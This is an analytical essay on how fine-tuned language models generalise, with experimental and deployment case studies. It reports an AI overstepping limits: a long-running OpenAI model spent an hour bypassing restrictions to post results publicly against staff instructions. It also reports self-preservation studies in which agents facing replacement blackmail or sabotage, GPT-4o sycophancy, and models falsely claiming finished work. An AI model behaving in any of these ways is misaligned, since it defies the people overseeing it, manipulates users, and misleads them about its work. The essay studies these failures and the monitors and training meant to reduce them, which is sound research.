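Preference-based training carried over well to new customers and new labelers in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT. The test prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without feedback training, about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

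InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, despite very little feedback on such tasks. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting and usually didn't follow instructions in these areas. So the knowledge came from pretraining, and the habit of using it when asked carried over from the feedback. In CoinRun the skills carried over but the goal did not, whereas in InstructGPT something like a goal, following the user's instruction, carried over to tasks where labelers had rarely rewarded it. The tests were informal, and OpenAI's customers were more like one another than like a court or a hospital. Chaudhari and colleagues nonetheless describe RLHF models' generalisation to new prompts as impressive.

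*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) reports a more controlled comparison of reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). An automatic checker supplied the reward, so the experiment doesn't test learned reward models. In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. The training prompts set the value of jacks, queens and kings at 10, and the test prompts changed these values to 11, 12 and 13. For example, with a queen, a two and two aces, (10 + 2) × (1 + 1) is correct under the training rule but wrong under the test rule, where 12 × 2 × 1 × 1 works. In the other task, the model had to navigate streets using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

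All the models started from the same 11-billion-parameter vision-language model with some supervised training. The table shows their results under the changed rules, as the share of card games solved and the share of correct navigation steps.

| Task | Before further training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
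| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The training tasks were equally ambiguous for both methods, because the rules "queens are worth 10" and "use the values in the prompt" gave the same answers throughout training, much as the coin and the end of the level gave the same reward. Yet reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules in all four cases, while further supervised training made it worse. The learning method evidently affected which rule the model adopted. The gains on the card game were small, however, and the model still failed about 85% of the games after reinforcement learning.

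The title of Chu and colleagues' paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, is too general. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning usually generalises better, but cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after supervised training on a stronger model's answers. It proposes closing the gap by filtering the training examples. If that works, some of the difference comes from the data rather than the algorithm.

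### Training with reasons

A developer who can't demonstrate every situation might explain what the demonstrations are meant to teach. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this with conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or no general principle.

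The researchers trained two copies of a language model with 8 billion parameters on the same conversations, which expressed preferences about cheese. Before this, one copy was trained on synthetic documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. After the cheese training, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers on economic and cultural questions. The researchers had chosen both directions beforehand. Averaged over four training seeds, each effect was stronger with the cheese training than with the documents alone.

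They then applied the method to agents that discover they may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. The documents discussed why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The later training used only short conversations without tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before these methods | 68% | 54% |
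| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The advantage may depend on how much other training a model gets. With up to 80,000 example conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful actions even without the documents, so the test could no longer distinguish the methods. Li and colleagues also compared documents that gave five bare rules with longer versions that added either explanations of the values behind each rule or detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a safety rule into an excuse for harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning fell from 20% of cases to 2% with explanations and 12% with subrules.

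Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4. They averaged its misbehaviour over three scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
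| More of the same, with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is striking because every training example showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test. The last row is even more relevant to unfamiliar inputs because the advice data is much less like the test. In that data, the user has the dilemma and the AI has no tools. Training on it still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely matched the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader assessment. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from those scenarios it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

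The evidence that the reasons themselves made the difference is weaker. The most important step in producing the advice data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without that step the rate was 19%. Rewriting probably changed tone, care and accuracy as well as reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain several of their findings or rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. All of these results come from researchers at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, working with artificial scenarios, so outside replication would be valuable.

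### Broadening the training set

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, proposes that developers train models on far more varied decisions than their next product will require. In its author's analogy, a network trained to recognise forks with three and five prongs may also recognise one with four, but a fork with two wooden prongs seen from below through a glass table is much further from its training. Developers could add new kinds of decision, such as whether to help a persuasive user copy the model's own weights to an outside computer, and vary the setting, length and incidental details of decisions already in the training set.

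The author presents this as one part of a larger effort and gives reasons for caution. Training a model to conclude that it would never seek power might fail if most of its other training rewards seeking power, because a model that reasons well could notice the conflict. The method could also seem to work but then fail on the decisions that matter most.

Some of the experiments described above support part of the proposal. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels changed what CoinRun agents learned, and including unused tools in the prompt improved Claude's behaviour as an agent. But the kind of variety matters. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of varied academic language tasks. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred the resulting models to a simpler baseline less than 30% of the time, while they preferred InstructGPT to the baseline 73% of the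 time.

A good test of the proposal would be to train several copies of one model on equal amounts of data, so that extra text could not explain any gain. Some copies would see many kinds of decision in few settings, others would see few kinds in many settings, and a control group would see more of the usual data. The researchers would name the test decisions in advance and keep whole kinds of decision out of every training set. The proposal would gain support if the copies with broader training behaved better on the test decisions, if their advantage held up as those decisions became less like the training data, and if repeated runs gave similar results. It would lose support if those copies improved only on decisions much like the ones they were trained on. The post's author suggests starting with modest fine-tuning experiments and then building realistic mock-ups of crucial decisions.

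### Instability or consistent generalisation

Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour on unfamiliar inputs was consistent across random seeds in each of their games. If it had varied between training runs, some CoinRun agents would have chased a moved coin and others would have run past it, depending only on the seed. In every variation that Barzdukas and colleagues tried, training on one set of questions made performance on the other set worse, and on average over four training seeds the cheese models followed the documents they had read. These results are more like the BERT copies' shared failure on passive sentences than their widely varying scores on swapped subjects and objects.

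Most of the failures are therefore better described as systematic generalisation in a direction that nobody chose. Emergent misalignment is the most mixed case. Its strength varied between runs, but its direction didn't, and activations measured beforehand partly predicted which answers would go wrong. The effect of changing Claude's name is closer to the second kind of instability, sensitivity to small changes in input, although its direction was also consistent.

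This evidence is somewhat selected, since researchers are more likely to publish clear patterns than muddled ones. Several of these experiments also forced a choice between two neat alternatives. Averaging over four or five seeds can hide disagreement on individual answers, as it did for image networks. A real deployment presents many ambiguities at once, and in some of them the alternatives may be more evenly matched than the coin and the wall. Chance would have the most influence in those cases.

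Developers find a consistent failure harder to notice but easier to study. If they trained ten CoinRun agents and compared them, they would see no sign of a fault, because all ten would run to the wall. Moving the coin away from the wall once would reveal the fault in any of the agents, but someone would have to think of that test.

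## Failures observed in deployed systems

After a release, users try a system on inputs that its developer never thought to test. The failures they find are evidence about real use, on a larger scale than any experiment provides. But a developer usually releases one trained model and keeps its training data private, so outsiders can't retrain the model to see whether a failure recurs, or check which inputs were unfamiliar to it. They depend heavily on the developer's diagnosis, which may not mention unfamiliar inputs.

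### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Staff could see the problem by 27 April. That night the company changed the model's system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

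OpenAI's update generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and a small group of users who received it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the researchers' term for this kind of excessive agreement. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts and later called that the wrong decision.

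In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to relying too much on short-term feedback. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed. There, OpenAI lists several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It does not attribute the sycophancy to unfamiliar inputs in either explanation.

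A change in weights can produce this result on a perfectly familiar prompt. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering answer 0, while users' ratings give them 0 and 0.8. If the main signal has 60% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.32. With 40% of the weight, the scores are 0.40 and 0.48. If the reference policy gave both answers equal chances and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy goes from making the honest answer about 16 times as likely as the flattering one to making it less than half as likely. (OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.)

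Most of the failure seems to come from training towards the wrong target. The ratings and the early trial both drew on ChatGPT's users, so both reflected roughly the inputs the model would receive after release. The trial is also a rough check for over-optimisation on unfamiliar answers, because users judged the updated model's own answers and still approved of them.

Distribution shift may have played a smaller part. OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone choosing a font, so this shift could make the model's existing flattery more harmful without changing how it answers.

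### A reward that spread

OpenAI has reported a case in which a behaviour spread beyond the inputs on which it had been rewarded. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", mostly in metaphors, rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

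Responses in the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The remaining third appeared in responses to which OpenAI had never applied the reward. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from responses with those instructions to responses without them.

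Some of the later growth came from training on the habit directly rather than from transfer. OpenAI found many answers mentioning goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised training data. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had already retired that personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

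The odd habit of mentioning goblins kept appearing across successive models, much as every CoinRun agent ran to the wall. OpenAI could trace this fault unusually easily because a program can count a rare word. A slight increase in overconfidence could have spread in the same way without anyone noticing.

### Long conversations

In February 2023, soon after releasing its Bing chatbot, Microsoft found that sessions of 15 or more questions could go wrong. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* reports this finding and Microsoft's admission that it had not expected people to use the chatbot for social entertainment. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* describes a limited preview with people in more than 169 countries. Microsoft then limited sessions to five messages to keep too much context from confusing the model, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions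 with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023).

OpenAI described a more serious version of the problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025). The company wrote that its safeguards for people in distress work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a crisis line at first but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* that the parents of a 16-year-old boy were suing the company over his suicide, in which they say ChatGPT assisted.

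A conversation of 200 messages is far from a short one by most measures of distance, and much of it is the model's own earlier text, so length probably moves the input away from what the feedback covered. But OpenAI doesn't say how long its training conversations were, and the word "degrade" doesn't identify a cause. A model might also lose track of early messages even after plenty of training on long conversations. People who talk to a chatbot for hours about their distress may raise harder subjects than other users do.

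Longer conversations are riskier partly because they contain more replies. If every reply had a 0.1% chance of violating a safeguard, however long the conversation, a violation would occur in about 1% of conversations with 10 replies and about 18% of those with 200. OpenAI's statement implies that individual replies also get worse as conversations get longer. To measure this, a developer could put the same message at the end of short and long conversations and compare the replies, then repeat the comparison after adding long conversations to the training.

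OpenAI acknowledges in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it was still developing better tests for conversations about distress when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It updated the model on 3 October and published results that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The next table compares the improvement on deliberately difficult tests with OpenAI's estimate of the improvement in real use.

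| Subject | Undesired answers in tests, before and after | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For two of the three subjects, the tests showed a larger improvement than OpenAI estimated for actual use. The comparison is rough, because relevant conversations are rare (about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts) and clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, since it chose difficult examples.

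OpenAI built a separate test for long conversations from realistic cases likely to cause failure, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that further training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm where the risk emerged gradually. If that means the rate of safe responses rose by half, the earlier rate was at most 67%. The two figures don't conflict, because the models and tests differed, but they show that a reliability figure for "long conversations" means little without a description of the conversations.

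### Tasks that last for hours

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) concerns a model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. When a limited group inside the company began using it under monitoring, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

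In one case, staff told the model to post the results of a machine-learning task only to the company's internal Slack. The task's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, and the model did that instead, after spending about an hour finding a way past the technical limits that should have prevented it. Earlier models had given up on posting publicly when they met the same kind of obstacle.

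That detail makes the diagnosis less obvious. Earlier models may also have tried to follow the public instructions but stopped too early to do harm. If so, they had the same fault in choosing between instructions, and the new model's persistence exposed it. A test in which no model could complete the unwanted action would have missed the fault in all of them.

OpenAI also found that its models' recall of instructions got worse during long tasks. When it trained a model to recall them better, the model stayed aligned for longer. This is fairly good evidence of a gap in the earlier training. But OpenAI gives no figures, and the training might have improved recall in tasks of every length, not just long ones. Kutasov and colleagues identified a gap in training data more directly when they traced Claude 4's misbehaviour as an agent largely to safety training on chats without tools.

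OpenAI explains that a test should match the kind and length of tasks in real use, and that the match will never be perfect. This comes close to blaming unfamiliar conditions, but it applies to OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI doesn't say that the model's training tasks were too short.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that examines the whole task, since a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. Because these replays used known failures, they can't show how well the safeguards work on new ones. OpenAI restored limited access and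 reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published, but a rare failure might not appear in so short a period.

### Measured gaps between tests and use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports how often failures occurred in ChatGPT before and after users' inputs changed, which none of the accounts above does. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had a new model write one instead. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the results to forecast how often each would occur after release. Across several releases, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

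OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies might correspond to about 7 or 15 in practice. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

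An error this large might look like the effect of unfamiliar inputs. Williams and colleagues checked by running the simulation a second time with conversations from GPT-5.4's own users. For each kind of misbehaviour, this splits the error into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}}=\frac{\text{simulated rate, old inputs}}{\text{simulated rate, new inputs}}\times\frac{\text{simulated rate, new inputs}}{\text{real rate, new inputs}}$$

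The errors came from changes in what users typed between the two releases and from flaws in the simulation, such as tools that behaved differently from the real ones. The simulation flaws caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the change in users' inputs altered none of the 20 rates by more than that.

This is some of the best available evidence on distribution shift in real use, but the shift was mild. The same product served similar people a few months apart, and the researchers left out business customers, file attachments and the coding agent Codex. Williams and colleagues caution that the result doesn't establish robustness to a major change in what a model can do. The team also improved its simulation after GPT-5.4's release and revised the forecasts, though it did so before looking at the outcomes.

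The simulation's average score was no better than that from assuming each rate would stay the same, although it did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was more useful for large changes. It correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts selected for difficulty, was right in only 7 of them, about as many as guessing would get.

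Difficult tests may mislead partly because they differ from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues asked a model to decide whether conversations came from a test or from real users. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of conversations from conventional test sets as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In this case the unusual inputs come from the developer's tests rather than from users, who are the usual concern. If a model behaves well only in situations that resemble tests, its good results won't carry over to ordinary use.

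Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a larger shift in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had recent OpenAI models reply to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. Despite the gap of two to three years, failure rates on these conversations were, on average, within about a factor of three of the rates in current use. Models that failed more often on the old conversations also tended to fail more often in real use.

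The old conversations were much less useful for predicting failures involving tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these six kinds of failure than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include these six, unless a few extreme cases account for most of the larger figure. Larger errors for these failures are still plausible, because WildChat contains little work of this kind and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

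### Failures that nobody reports

These cases may all be exceptions, and models may handle most unfamiliar inputs acceptably without anyone writing about it. The measured rates give this some support. Williams and colleagues put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 267.7 per 100,000 replies, or about one in 370. Chatbots constantly receive new questions, so a rate this low would be hard to explain if they usually failed on them.

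But the rate could be low overall and still be high on unfamiliar inputs. If 1% of messages were unfamiliar and all the fabricated facts occurred in replies to them, the model would fabricate something in about 27% of those replies. Nobody has published a breakdown that rules this out. The graders also looked for particular kinds of misbehaviour, so an answer could pass every check and still be wrong or badly suited to the user.

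Measurement can miss very rare failures, just as a training sample can miss a rare kind of question. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A service with 100 million messages a day could have up to 500 such failures daily.

Companies also choose what to disclose, and often explain a failure after the public has noticed it. For example, ChatGPT users had already complained about the flattery, and other researchers had seen and used the results that the long-running model posted on GitHub. Most of the detailed accounts come from OpenAI, but this doesn't mean its models fail more often than those of companies that publish less.

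Failures that become public are also more consistent than failures in general. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a model that flattered many of them in the same way attracted attention within days. If a model gives a Welsh tenant the wrong notice period, but the right one when the tenant rewords the question, the error looks like an isolated mistake. Many such errors might never be publicly reported, although they would be much better examples of instability than the flattery or the goblins.
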